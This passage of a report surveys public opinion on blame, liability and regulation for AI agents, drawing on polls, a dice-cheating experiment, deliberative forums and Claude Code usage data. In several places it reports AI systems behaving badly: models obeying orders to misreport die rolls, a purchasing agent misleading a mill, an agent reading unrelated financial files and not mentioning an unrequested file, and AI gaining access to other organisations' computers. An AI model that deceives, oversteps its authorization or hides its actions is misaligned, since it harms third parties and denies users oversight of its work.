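| All three at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Participant 167, second answer | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Participant 99, second answer | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Participant 33, second answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Participant 167 shifted all of the AI's blame to the company. Participant 99 kept the other three parties' shares in proportion by dividing each by 0.85, which raised the company's share from 40 to about 47. Participant 33 blamed the company less than before.

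When the AI was taken off the list, the user's or the victim's share of the blame rose in 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI. In 26 of the 95 judgments that could be rescaled, it rose by more than it would have if the AI's share had been divided in proportion to the blame the others already had. No comparison group answered twice with the AI still on the list, so some of these changes may have been second thoughts unrelated to its removal. Still, people treated the AI's fault as more or less entirely the company's in only about a quarter of the judgments.

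This can decide who pays. Under contributory negligence, a rule in some American states, a victim who is even slightly at fault gets nothing. If the mill sued for negligence and jurors shifted 5 percentage points of fault from the agent to the mill for not checking, the mill would lose the whole $2,000. Under comparative negligence, which deducts only the victim's share of the fault, it would lose $100.

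Many of the 65 percent seem to want someone to answer for AI's decisions without having decided who that should be. Most of the 65 percent probably aren't confused about what AI is.

### Which company, and for what?

Answers are clearer when surveys ask people to choose among humans and organisations. After reports that AI systems had gained access to other organisations' computers during internal testing, YouGov asked the British public who was most responsible. Fifty-six percent chose the company that built and deployed the AI, and 14 percent chose the individual researchers or engineers. The published answers add up to 99 percent, so either the AI wasn't an option or almost nobody chose it. The Collective Intelligence Project reports, without giving a percentage, that most participants in the sixth round of Global Dialogues also put the main responsibility on AI's builders rather than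 on users or regulators.

When one company builds an AI and another uses it, people mostly blame the one using it. YouGov asked over 18,000 consumers in 17 markets who was most to blame when a chatbot gives wrong information. Fifty-four percent chose the company using the chatbot, 26 percent its developer and 3 percent the customers.

That result suggests people may blame the bakery, even though its owner is the agent's user and people tend to judge users leniently. The agent misled the mill, and to the mill, the bakery resembles the company using the chatbot. None of these surveys asked about a user who gains from what the AI did to someone else, and people may well judge such a user more harshly.

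The developers in Balic's survey were more inclined to spread the blame. Forty-three percent said that all parties share responsibility when an agent makes a critical mistake, while 27 percent chose the developers who created it. "All parties" included the agent, according to the paper's text. Shared responsibility is easy to agree with because it leaves open how much each party bears, and it suits people who build agents themselves. The 43 percent figure is as doubtful as the survey's other figures, because here too the answers in the paper's table don't match the printed question.

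Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has asked far more people about legal liability. YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over for the company in November and December 2025, using its online panel and weighting the answers to match the population. Anthropic (2026) reports that 47 percent chose holding AI companies legally liable for harm as one of their top three ways to ensure that AI serves humanity's interests, more than chose any other option. Forty-nine percent wanted the government to play more than a minimal role in liability for harm, and only 15 percent trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used.

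Forty-seven percent chose liability, but people could pick only three options, so the rest don't necessarily oppose it. In YouGov's British survey, where respondents could support several measures, 64 percent wanted companies to be legally liable for damage caused by AI. The published results don't show how far respondents thought this liability should go. Someone could want AI companies to pay when a medical AI injures a patient and still think that the bakery owner should repay the mill.

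### Profiting from a lie nobody ordered

The bakery owner may not have expected the agent to lie, but some people are happy to gain from a lie if they don't have to ask for it. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues found this in a dice experiment, published in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025). They showed 597 American adults ten die rolls and paid them according to the numbers reported, from 1 cent for a one to 6 cents for a six. Honest reports earned 35 cents in total, and reporting only sixes earned 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others had a machine report them, and instructed it in one of three ways.

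| Who reported, and how | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Entered each roll | 95% |
| A machine following rules | Said what to report for each number on the die | about 75% |
| A machine learning from examples | Chose an honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest set of reports to train it on | about 50% |
| A machine pursuing a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

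Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by the moral discomfort of cheating, which includes having to see oneself as dishonest. Someone who writes the rule "if the die shows one, report six" has plainly told the machine to lie. Someone who turns the dial towards profit also gets extra money from false reports, but the machine works out which rolls to change, so that person can say, and perhaps believe, that they only asked for profit.

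The instruction "Find the cheapest supplier" can work the same way. An owner who suspects that the agent will bend the rules can get the charity discount without mentioning charities, and can later say truthfully that they only asked for the cheapest supplier. Other people may accept the excuse, too. Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed the user far less for asking an AI to make money than for telling it to hack banks.

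However, wanting a low price is weaker evidence of dishonesty than turning the dial toward profit, because a bakery can save money honestly by finding a cheaper mill, whereas lying was the only way to raise profit in the dice experiment. The 15 percent counted as honest also include only people who set the dial to full accuracy, so some of the other 85 percent asked for just a little more profit. Deniability can't fully explain the dishonesty, because honesty fell by 20 points even when participants had to write explicit rules, which the researchers hadn't expected. Perhaps having a machine enter the false number is enough to make lying easier.

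People mostly instruct real agents in words, and instructions in words led to less cheating than the dial did. In a further experiment, 390 people wrote instructions for both human and AI helpers. They reported that about 25 percent of their instructions asked for some cheating, and they didn't ask the AI to cheat significantly more often than they asked the humans to. When told to cheat fully, about half of the human helpers refused, although they lost money by refusing. But GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet obeyed 98 percent of the time, and Llama 3.3 obeyed 79 percent.

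Those models are old, and current ones may behave differently. The best remedy was to add an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's instructions. The software company could add a ban on false statements to every order its agent handles, so the bakery owner wouldn't have to think of it.

Köbis and colleagues found nearly the same rates of honesty when they repeated the dice experiment with 801 people who could choose whether to delegate. In a version about paying tax, AI again obeyed orders to cheat more often than people did. The same team ran both repeats, so an independent one would be more convincing. But *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) found that delegation made people more cooperative in a game about avoiding a shared loss.

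Users can also profit from dishonesty without giving any instruction, by choosing a dishonest agent. When Köbis and colleagues let people pick an agent after seeing its earlier die-roll reports, people preferred dishonest agents and were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. A bakery owner who notices that one agent keeps finding unusually low prices could keep using it without asking how it finds them.

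## What limits does the public want on how AI is developed?

A bakery owner can limit what one purchasing agent does, but can't decide whether companies build agents that lie, or how powerful the next ones will be. Most Americans want the government to keep AI under human control, and they support safety standards even if these slow AI down. But people who already think AI is moving too fast give up little by accepting slower progress. Far fewer Americans would choose to stop development if binding rules were an option. Most people have little confidence in the companies that build AI or in the government that would have to restrain them.

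### Keeping AI under human control

In late September 2026, AP-NORC, a research centre of the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, asked a probability sample of 2,140 adults what the government's priorities on AI should be (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). About 8 in 10 called it "extremely" or "very" important to keep AI under human control (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026), and about as many said this of protecting workers. Most also gave high ratings to limiting environmental harm and growing the economy. Only about half did so for promoting innovation, and slightly fewer for competing with China.

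Respondents rated each goal separately, so they didn't have to choose between them. At least 3 in 10 must have rated both human control and innovation as highly important, since the two shares add up to about 130 percent.

"Human control" is also vaguer when applied to AI as a whole than to an agent that books flights. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that advocates "a more cautious path" in AI development according to TIME, asked an opt-in sample of 1,007 likely voters about more specific measures. Its report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), found that 86 percent agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 82 percent agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it.

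The institute mentions cutting the power to a data centre, blocking access to a model, and restricting the chips that AI needs as possible off switches, but its question didn't specify any of these. Someone who wants the company to control the switch and someone who wants the government to control it could both support an off switch.

### Rogue AI and people who misuse it

Some of the demand for control comes from fear of disaster. In September 2026, after a series of warnings about rogue AI agents, Quinnipiac University found that 38 percent of Americans were very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and another 35 percent were somewhat concerned. In a poll earlier that month, about two thirds saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

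Yet when Quinnipiac University asked respondents which worried them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents doing so. The two dangers call for partly different limits. An off switch would help against an agent that ignores its instructions, but a criminal whose AI follows instructions has no reason to use one. Governments would need to prevent misuse with rules about who can use the most capable systems and for what. An AI under full human control could still do the harm that most respondents feared more. Some of AP-NORC's respondents, though, may have taken "human control" to include keeping AI out of the wrong hands.

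### Slowing down or stopping

Quinnipiac University also asked people to choose among four options for what AI companies in the United States should do. Forty-seven percent wanted them to slow down, and 30 percent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. The other two options drew at most 23 percent combined. That month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but wanted to slow development rather than stop it.

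Other polls appear to show about twice as much support for stopping. The Future of Life Institute, which in 2023 called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, sponsored a survey of 2,000 adults in autumn 2025. In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), just under two thirds supported an immediate pause until AI is proven safe. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports that 67 percent favour pausing AI that can outperform humans at most tasks until stronger regulations are in place.

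Much of the difference seems to come from the other options people were offered. The AI Policy Institute asked about banning systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, and compared the ban with two different alternatives.

| Source | Alternative to a pause or ban | Support for the pause or ban |
|---|---|---|
| Verasight, 2025 | Opposing it | 67% |
| Bryson Gillette, 2025 | Opposing it | just under two thirds |
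| AI Policy Institute, 2026 | No regulation | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University, 2026 | Slowing down, or two other options | 30% |
| AI Policy Institute, 2026 | Mandatory safety standards | 21% |

Around two thirds of people support a pause on AI development when it is the only restriction offered, but most choose a milder restriction when they can. The Future of Life Institute's survey fits this pattern, since nearly three quarters of its respondents supported slow, heavily regulated development. Respondents judged each approach separately, so they could support more than one, and more than a third must have supported both slow development and an immediate pause.

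Most supporters of a pause would presumably let development resume once AI is proven safe. But people may disagree about what counts as proof, so the pause could last for a month or for decades. A smaller group appears to object on principle. Thirty percent of the Future of Life Institute's respondents thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, which the survey defined as AI that significantly exceeds the best human performance at virtually all mental tasks.

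### What happens when safety has a cost?

In Quinnipiac University's poll, 91 percent said it was very or somewhat important for the country to establish guardrails for AI. Nearly as many, 86 percent, supported making companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", while 9 percent were opposed.

But most people probably don't see slower development as a drawback. In AP-NORC's poll the same month, 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast, although other pollsters' figures differ somewhat. Someone who wants AI to slow down would see both the standards and the resulting slowdown as benefits.

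Some pollsters ask a harder question, which sets caution against something else people might want. Quinnipiac University asked whether safety or staying at the forefront of innovation was more important (International Business Times, *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival*, 2026). A Fox News poll of registered voters set caution against competition with countries like China (Balara, *Voters say go slow on AI development*, 2025). The Axios Harris 100, a business poll, contrasted getting AI right with advancing rapidly (The Daily Beast, *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI*). Rutgers University asked people to choose between strict regulation because of AI's risks and minimal regulation to promote innovation.

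| Source | Cautious option | Other option |
|---|---|---|
| International Business Times | Safety: 81% | Staying at the forefront: 14% |
| Balara | Careful development: about 80% | Rapid development to stay ahead: about 20% |
| The Daily Beast | Getting AI right, even if slower: 77% | Advancing rapidly: 23% |
| Rutgers University | Strict regulation: 59% | Minimal regulation: 25% |

More respondents favour caution than the alternative in every survey question, but the margin is smallest in the Rutgers question, the only one that names a policy, strict regulation. Even people who think companies are already careful can favour caution, but strict regulation means that the government tells companies what to do. Rutgers respondents were much less opposed to a narrower rule. About three quarters wanted employers, companies and schools to disclose when AI evaluates or makes decisions about people,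 and fewer than 6 percent disagreed.

President Trump has resisted slowing AI down because China might gain an advantage, according to Fortune. The Fox News result suggests that most voters don't find this argument decisive, though some may see no trade-off because they doubt that a careful United States would fall behind. In a 2024 AI Policy Institute poll reported by TIME, 50 percent chose using America's lead to stop any country from building a powerful AI, through safety restrictions and testing, while 23 percent chose building it as fast as possible to outpace China.

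Staying ahead of other countries is also a distant concern for most people. Pollsters could ask a more demanding question by naming something respondents would miss themselves. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 83 percent said curing diseases was a good reason to develop AI as capable as human experts. Pollsters could ask those people whether they would still support a pause if it delayed new treatments by two years, then five, then ten. Their answers would measure a control premium for society as a whole, which none of the four polls in the table does.

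The AI Policy Institute asked people whether they would allow or ban a local data centre, a large building full of computers that run AI. If there were no rules for the centre's AI, 57 percent would ban it and 21 percent would allow it. If the centre came with safety requirements, security standards and job protections such as retraining, 38 percent would ban it and 47 percent would allow it.

The 47 percent is a better measure of acceptance than the institute's other claim, that 72 percent of Democrats and 76 percent of Republicans accept a data centre with such guardrails. Those figures match a different question, which offered only a regulated or an unregulated data centre, and 73 percent of all voters chose the regulated one. Someone who wants no data centre would still prefer the regulated one.

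### Choosing between regulations in seven countries

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used a conjoint experiment to find out what kind of AI regulation people want. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, using quotas for age, gender and education. Respondents chose between pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or war. Each proposal prioritised either safety or innovation, put either governments or technology companies in charge, and worked either nationally or internationally.

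Proposals that prioritised safety were 12 percentage points more popular than those that prioritised innovation, or about 56 against 44 percent. This understates how often safety won when the two were in direct competition. If a computer set each feature independently, both proposals had the same priority in half of the pairs, and each of those proposals won half the time. If p is the share who chose safety when the proposals differed, then

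0.56 = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × p,

which gives p = 0.62. So safety would beat innovation by about 62 to 38 percent, a clear lead but much smaller than the 81 to 14 in Quinnipiac University's poll.

One reason is that the experiment included countries where the preference for safety was weaker. It was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States and more modest in India, and in China it could have been due to chance. Respondents also had two other features to consider, and both proposals involved regulating AI, so even someone who chose innovation was choosing a form of regulation.

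People cared much less about who regulates AI and at what level. They favoured governments over companies and international over national regulation by about 3 points each. These preferences also varied more between countries. Brazilians slightly preferred to let technology companies regulate themselves, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. Chinese respondents preferred national regulation, and Americans had no clear preference between national and international regulation.

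Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that the American approach, which emphasises innovation, markets and national flexibility, conflicts with what Americans want. Their results support this on safety and government authority, but not on national flexibility. The mismatch is also milder than their conclusion suggests, because when people in the seven countries rated proposals one at a time, even proposals with the less popular features scored above the midpoint of the scale on average. Many people could therefore accept the kind of regulation they like less.

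### Who would enforce the limits?

*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,000 American adults by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, in March and April 2025. On a ten-point scale, 78 percent rated the importance of monitoring and overseeing the most capable AI systems at 6 or higher, and 48 percent rated it 10. When asked whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" these systems, respondents most often chose "None of the above".

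Sargent and colleagues treat that answer as having no opinion, but some people may have meant that they trust none of the institutions on the list. More than half of those who chose an institution picked a partnership, either between several countries or between government and business.

The preference for partnerships is surprising because 72 percent also gave a 6 or higher to the importance of the United States leading the world in AI. To see how the two attitudes fit together, the researchers used a multinomial logit regression, which estimates how each attitude changes the odds of one answer compared with another. For a multinational partnership, the equation is roughly

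ln(P(multinational) / P(none of the above)) = a + 0.208 × M + 0.162 × L + other factors,

where M is the importance of monitoring, L is the importance of American leadership and a is a constant. Raising e to the power of a coefficient converts it into a change in odds. Each extra point for monitoring multiplies the odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "None of the above" by about 1.23, and each extra point for American leadership multiplies them by about 1.18.

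People who wanted America to lead were more likely to trust a multinational partnership. But they were more likely to choose any of the institutions, and the corresponding figure for the US government was slightly higher, at 1.26. Wanting national leadership seems to be associated more with having an opinion on the subject than with rejecting cooperation.

These results are weaker evidence about regulators than the researchers suggest, because running an AI and overseeing it are different jobs. A respondent who wanted a company to operate the most powerful AI and a government agency to inspect it would have had to choose one of them.

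Most Americans lack confidence in the institutions most likely to enforce limits on AI. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 67 percent of respondents to Pew Research Center's February survey had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. About six in ten weren't confident that American companies would develop and use it responsibly, so at least a quarter must lack confidence in both. In Quinnipiac University's September poll, 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and only 3 percent had a lot. Trust in businesses that use AI is also low. Gallup (2026) found that 27 percent of Americans trusted them at least somewhat to use it responsibly, down from 31 percent a year earlier.

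People can distrust the government and still want it to do more. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026, and 65 percent said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Someone who thinks that could reasonably tell Pew they lack confidence in the government's regulation. They may also see no alternative, since companies can ignore their own promises more easily than a law. The AI Policy Institute's respondents preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62 to 24 percent.

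Involving independent experts may help resolve public disagreement over who should oversee AI. In Gallup's 2025 survey, 97 percent wanted rules for AI safety, but they disagreed about who should write them. Fifty-four percent chose the government and 53 percent chose companies working together, so some people chose both. More people, 72 percent, supported having independent experts test AI systems. Respondents to the Future of Life Institute's survey similarly put international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations ahead of technology companies when asked who should decide how to develop advanced AI.

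### How the parties changed places

Republicans and Democrats have swapped positions on whom to trust since 2024, when Joe Biden was president.

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Not confident in government to regulate AI (Pew): Republicans | 70% | 61% |
| Not confident in government to regulate AI (Pew): Democrats | 54% | 74% |
| Confident in AI to act in the public interest (Rutgers): Republicans | 45% | 56% |
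| Confident in AI to act in the public interest (Rutgers): Democrats | 56% | 44% |

The simplest explanation for Pew's result is that people trust the government more when their own party runs it. The Rutgers result is harder to explain because the question was about AI itself. Perhaps people now associate AI with the Trump administration and the executives who work with it. Democrats are also now more likely than Republicans to lack confidence in AI companies (65 to 53 percent), though the parties hardly differed on this in 2024.

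Despite the reversal, 62 percent of Democrats and 57 percent of Republicans in the Rutgers survey wanted strict regulation. Similar shares of both parties told AP-NORC that human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation should be high priorities. The AI Policy Institute calls partisan differences "negligible", which is fair for its questions about off switches and safety standards, where the parties were about five points apart, but not for AI policy in general. The parties agree less on how urgent the problem is than on what the government should prevent. In AP-NORC's poll, 76 percent of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, compared with 54 percent of Republicans. Republicans cared more about economic growth and competing with other countries, while Democrats cared more about the environment.

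Neither party has a clear advantage in public trust on AI. Labow reports that 23 percent trusted the Democrats more to handle it, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither.

### Is this support shallow?

There is good reason to doubt that people have thought these questions through. The Rutgers respondents scored low on a test about AI, which suggests that many people know little about it. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 23 percent called the potential extinction of humanity a bad reason not to develop superhuman AI. Some may have meant that they don't believe in the danger, but others probably misread the double negative.

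Survey respondents can also support regulation without giving anything up. A voter can agree that AI needs an off switch, then choose a candidate because of the price of groceries. Opinion may also change with the news. Lundgren and Tallberg compare AI with nuclear energy, where prominent events have quickly changed what people want from regulators. In 2023, according to AI Impacts, the polling company Public First found that 33 percent wanted to slow AI development, 39 percent wanted to continue at about the same pace and 11 percent wanted to accelerate. Three years later, 77 percent of Quinnipiac University's respondents wanted companies to slow down or stop, although part of that rise may be because the two polls offered different answer options.

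The large swings in support for a ban could occur even if people have firm views, since their answers can depend on the alternative offered. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 66 percent preferred mandatory standards to a ban, and 63 percent preferred a ban to no regulation. Those shares add up to 129 percent, so at least 29 percent must have preferred standards to a ban and a ban to no regulation. These people would choose the ban in one question and reject it in the other without changing their minds.

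Polls consistently find majority support for regulating AI. The institute asked about federal oversight in eight ways and found support of between 59 and 78 percent. The institute campaigns for caution, but Gallup, Rutgers University and the Annenberg Public Policy Center also found majorities for more regulation. The worry doesn't come mainly from people who have never tried AI. In the Rutgers survey, 48 percent of daily users were worried about it, compared with half of all adults.

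Bryson Gillette reports that people who knew more about what AI can do were more likely to support strong regulation. But the test gave credit for knowing that AI can deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, so people who had heard about AI's dangers would tend to score higher and to want more regulation, even if they knew little else about it. The finding is therefore a weak answer to the charge that people support regulation out of ignorance. Among those who considered themselves advanced or expert, an unusually high 46 percent supported unrestricted development. This group gave more support to regulating AI like pharmaceuticals, so some of them must have supported both policies or come very close to doing so.

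## Do views change after discussion or use?

People change some of their views on AI after discussing it with others and questioning experts. They tend to become more hopeful about AI, but also more insistent on knowing what an agent is doing. Using an agent seems to matter too, since long-standing users of one popular coding agent let it run without approval about twice as often as beginners. But this doesn't prove that experience changed their views, because people who disliked the agent may have stopped using it.

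### How a deliberative poll works

Many people who answer a poll about AI agents are thinking about the subject for the first time. Researchers use deliberative polls to find out what these people would think with more time and information. They survey a sample before and after its members read balanced material, question experts and talk in small groups.

*Beyond Polarization* (2026) describes how deliberation works on Stanford University's online platform. Researchers randomly assign people to deliberate or to join a control group. The deliberators read a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal, then meet in online rooms of about 5 to 12 people. Software manages the speaking queue and limits each turn to 45 seconds. When a room has finished its agenda, usually three to six proposals, its members write and rank questions for a panel of experts.

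The control group answers both surveys without deliberating. This matters because opinion can shift between the surveys for other reasons, such as a news story about a rogue agent. Researchers can subtract that shift:

effect of deliberation = change among deliberators − change in the control group.

If support for letting an agent pay household bills rises from 30 to 45 percent among people who deliberate and from 30 to 34 percent in the control group, deliberation accounts for 11 of the 15 points. This comparison can't show whether the briefing, the experts or a persuasive person in the room caused that change.

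### The Industry-Wide Forum

In November 2025, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a deliberative poll on AI agents with 503 people from the United States and India. Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal took part. According to the lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They were open to these riskier uses if agents came with safeguards for privacy or user control, such as having to get approval before acting.

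Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that participants consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. People in both countries also preferred agents that adapt to their culture, as long as the agents ask about it. For example, an agent ordering dinner for guests in Delhi should ask whether they eat meat instead of guessing from their location.

Both summaries describe the findings in words, without percentages from before and after the discussions, so it is unclear how many people changed their minds about medical and financial agents. Someone could oppose an agent that moves money freely and accept one that asks first, both before and after the discussions. The result would then show how much safeguards matter to people, but not that discussion had any effect. It is consistent with Global Dialogues, where about eight in ten participants preferred agents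 that ask before acting.

Neither summary mentions a control group. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, also by the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, had one a month earlier, and compared 202 deliberators across the United States with 273 people who didn't deliberate. The forum's sample was also fairly small for two countries. If half the participants came from each, the margin of error for either country would be about 6 points, and probably more, because people in the same room influence each other.

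The lab announced a second Industry-Wide Forum for 2026, with more companies and a wider range of subjects, but no results appear to be public as of early December.

### Before-and-after results from five countries

An earlier forum gives better evidence that discussion changes views on agents. In October 2024, Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab asked nearly 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey how agents should interact with users and how proactive they should be. Another 1,033 people formed the control group, according to the lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025).

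After discussion, participants in several countries became more positive about AI but remained cautious about some things. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that fewer agreed that more proactive agents are intrusive, and more agreed that agents help people become creative. A conference summary from the World Association for Public Opinion Research reports that Indian participants' support for letting users select and update what an agent remembers rose by 17.9 percent, the largest increase for any proposal. Their support for agent autonomy fell when agents didn't make clear what they were doing.

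At least in India, discussion seems to have made people pay more attention to the conditions under which an agent acts. This could also explain why participants in 2025 judged risky tasks differently depending on the safeguards.

Reported use of AI also rose. In Turkey, it went from nearly 70 to 84 percent. Stanford CDDRL treats the increase as a sign that people wanted to learn more about AI, and some probably tried a chatbot after the event. Others may have learned from the briefing that something they already used, such as a translation app, counts as AI.

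### Sponsors and vetters

The companies behind the Industry-Wide Forum sell agents or plan to use them, and had commercial reasons to take part. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab said in its announcement, *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*, that the forum would "improve product market fit" and help build trust and legitimacy with users.

The briefing materials were checked for balance and accuracy by outsiders, including the Collective Intelligence Project, the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology, and academics from two Indian universities. This is a real safeguard against slanted arguments. But the Collective Intelligence Project was not entirely an outsider, because it also advised the forum and describes itself as having joined the lab in the project. Its own survey fed into the forum too, so the agreement between the survey and the forum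 on asking for permission is weaker confirmation than it would be if they were independent.

People who vet a forum's briefing materials can correct a one-sided briefing more easily than they can change what participants are asked to discuss. The forum's guiding questions were how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them. Both presuppose that people will use agents. Participants could presumably still say that companies shouldn't offer agents for medical decisions at all, but the questions didn't prompt them to.

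The main finding also suits the sponsors. Muse already asks before it completes a purchase, so a public that accepts risky tasks with approval also accepts how Muse handles purchases. The finding about culture is less convenient for them, because participants in both countries preferred to be asked about their habits, and it is easier for a company to guess those from location and language. The forum evidently didn't just lead people to whatever was easiest for the companies, so the sponsorship is more reason to doubt the choice of questions than the answers.

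In July 2026 Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab invited industry leaders and researchers to a symposium, *Understanding AI Adoption* (2026), on subjects including the "obstacles people face in adopting AI". But a person who has thought about agents and decided against using them isn't necessarily facing an obstacle.

### What students regretted

People can't learn from discussion what it is like to have an agent act in their name. Pochampally and colleagues had 20 students try OpenClaw. All of them had used ChatGPT, but none had used an agent like OpenClaw. The researchers conclude that dissatisfied students mostly blamed actions that went beyond what they had authorized, rather than wrong output.

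The email to a professor caused the most regret. Most students thought its content was adequate or good, but 18 of the 20 said they had wanted a preview. Their average trust in the agent was 3.10 out of 5 for this task and at least 3.80 for every other task.

The email's quality may have mattered more than the researchers suggest. Students gave the agent its lowest success rating for the email (3.70 out of 5), and someone who has just sent a clumsy email has an extra reason to wish they had seen it first. The agent hadn't strictly exceeded its instructions, because the students had authorized it to send an email. But they hadn't approved that particular email, and many realized only afterwards that they cared about doing so.

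Two other complaints are clearer cases of an agent going too far. Several students were worried that the agent read financial documents unrelated to their question while looking for a tuition deadline. The other complaint was about the unrequested schedule file, which one student said the agent "failed to mention". Students rated the work highly in both cases, so wrong output can't explain their unease.

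Afterwards, 18 students considered OpenClaw riskier than an ordinary chatbot and 14 considered it more capable. None ruled out using it, though nine would use it only for low-risk personal tasks. Seven would use it for many everyday tasks. When asked what would help, 15 chose better previews and 13 chose stronger confirmation prompts.

How much the experience changed the students' minds is less clear. Before they started, 15 of the 20 were already worried about security and unintended actions, slightly more than were worried about accuracy. The researchers didn't ask the same questions before and after, and had no comparison group. Each session lasted only 45 minutes and used invented documents and a test email account, so the students had little time to get used to the agent and nothing of their own at risk.

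### How programmers' habits change

Anthropic has records of what people do over months with Claude Code, its coding agent, which can write and run software on a programmer's computer. When the company published its measurements in February 2026, Claude Code asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings, according to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), as republished by The Greek Courier.

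New Claude Code users let the agent approve all its own actions in roughly 20 percent of sessions, and users who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent, Blockchain News reports. Yet the experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for beginners. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that they interrupted particularly when something seemed unusual.

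Experienced users thus seem to move from approving each step to watching the agent and stopping it when necessary. However, interruptions may have risen partly because users who turn approvals off can no longer stop the agent by refusing an action and have to interrupt it instead.

Anthropic attributes the shift to gradually growing trust. The longest stretches of independent work grew smoothly to more than 40 minutes, without jumping when new models came out, so better models probably aren't the whole explanation. But Anthropic acknowledges that some users may have always wanted these settings and only later learned how to choose them.

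The same pattern could also arise because some people stop using the agent. In a group of 100 beginners, 20 might always turn approvals off and 80 might never do so. If all 20 but only 30 of the 80 reach 750 sessions, the share who turn approvals off rises from 20 to 40 percent (20 out of 50) without anyone changing their habits. Real users surely do change, and comparing veterans with their own first sessions would show how many, which comparing them with beginners can't.

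Anthropic later analysed about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people, which shows how common this kind of delegation has become. It also reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. But the analysed sessions average fewer than two per person, so they are of little use for following individuals over time.

Even users who keep approvals on accept 97 percent of the agent's requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, which takes this as a sign that checking can become a habit. It adds that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. If three requests in every hundred were dangerous, a user who refused only those would have the same approval rate as one who refused three at random.

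Anthropic has since made "auto mode" the default on several plans. In this mode, the agent can work longer without stopping for approval. The company says the mode was at least as good as manual review on every measure it tested, and that business customers who adopted it complete about 25 percent more code changes. Those customers may already have been faster before they adopted it.

The change makes future records harder to interpret. Users who never opened the settings will now appear to be comfortable letting the agent act without their approval, when previously they appeared to want to approve everything.

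### The 16 percent who say AI has acted for them

Most people don't program, and there are few records of what agents do for them. The consultancy EY surveyed more than 18,000 people in 23 markets for *As AI moves from advice to authority, who defines its limits?* (2026), and 16 percent said that in the past six months they had used AI that acted for them without human intervention. The report describes adoption as a matter of "what people do, not what they say", but all its figures on use are self-reported.

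| In the past six months | Share who said they had done it |
|---|---|
| Let AI refill a shopping cart and make purchases | 11% |
| Let AI manage finances and carry out banking tasks | 11% |
| Used an AI agent to buy a product | 10% |
| Used a self-driving vehicle or taxi | 9% |

Some respondents probably counted things most people wouldn't call an agent, such as a monthly order of coffee or a bank's automatic savings plan. Others may have counted a car that steers itself but still needs an attentive driver. Only 5 percent of Americans told Pew Research Center that they ever ride in a driverless car. The Collective Intelligence Project found in the sixth round of Global Dialogues that handing financial tasks to AI was "nearly nonexistent". These surveys used different samples and questions from EY's, so EY's figures aren't necessarily wrong, but 16 percent is best read as the share who believe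 AI has acted for them.

The four shares add up to 41 percent. If the 16 percent consists of everyone who reported at least one of the four things, they reported an average of two or three each. So either a small group of enthusiasts delegates a lot, or some respondents ticked more boxes than they should have.

EY's respondents, like the forum's, were more willing to let AI act alone when the risk was small. When asked what they would prefer in future, 36 percent wanted AI to apply discounts automatically, but only 14 percent wanted it to make investment decisions by itself.

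In the countries where AI use is most widespread, nearly a quarter of people said they had used AI that acts on its own, compared with 11 to 13 percent elsewhere. People in those high-use countries were also more comfortable with AI, which EY attributes to their experience with it. But they were also about twice as likely to have had training in AI, and they may have been more enthusiastic before they used it.

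### Users are more hopeful, and just as worried

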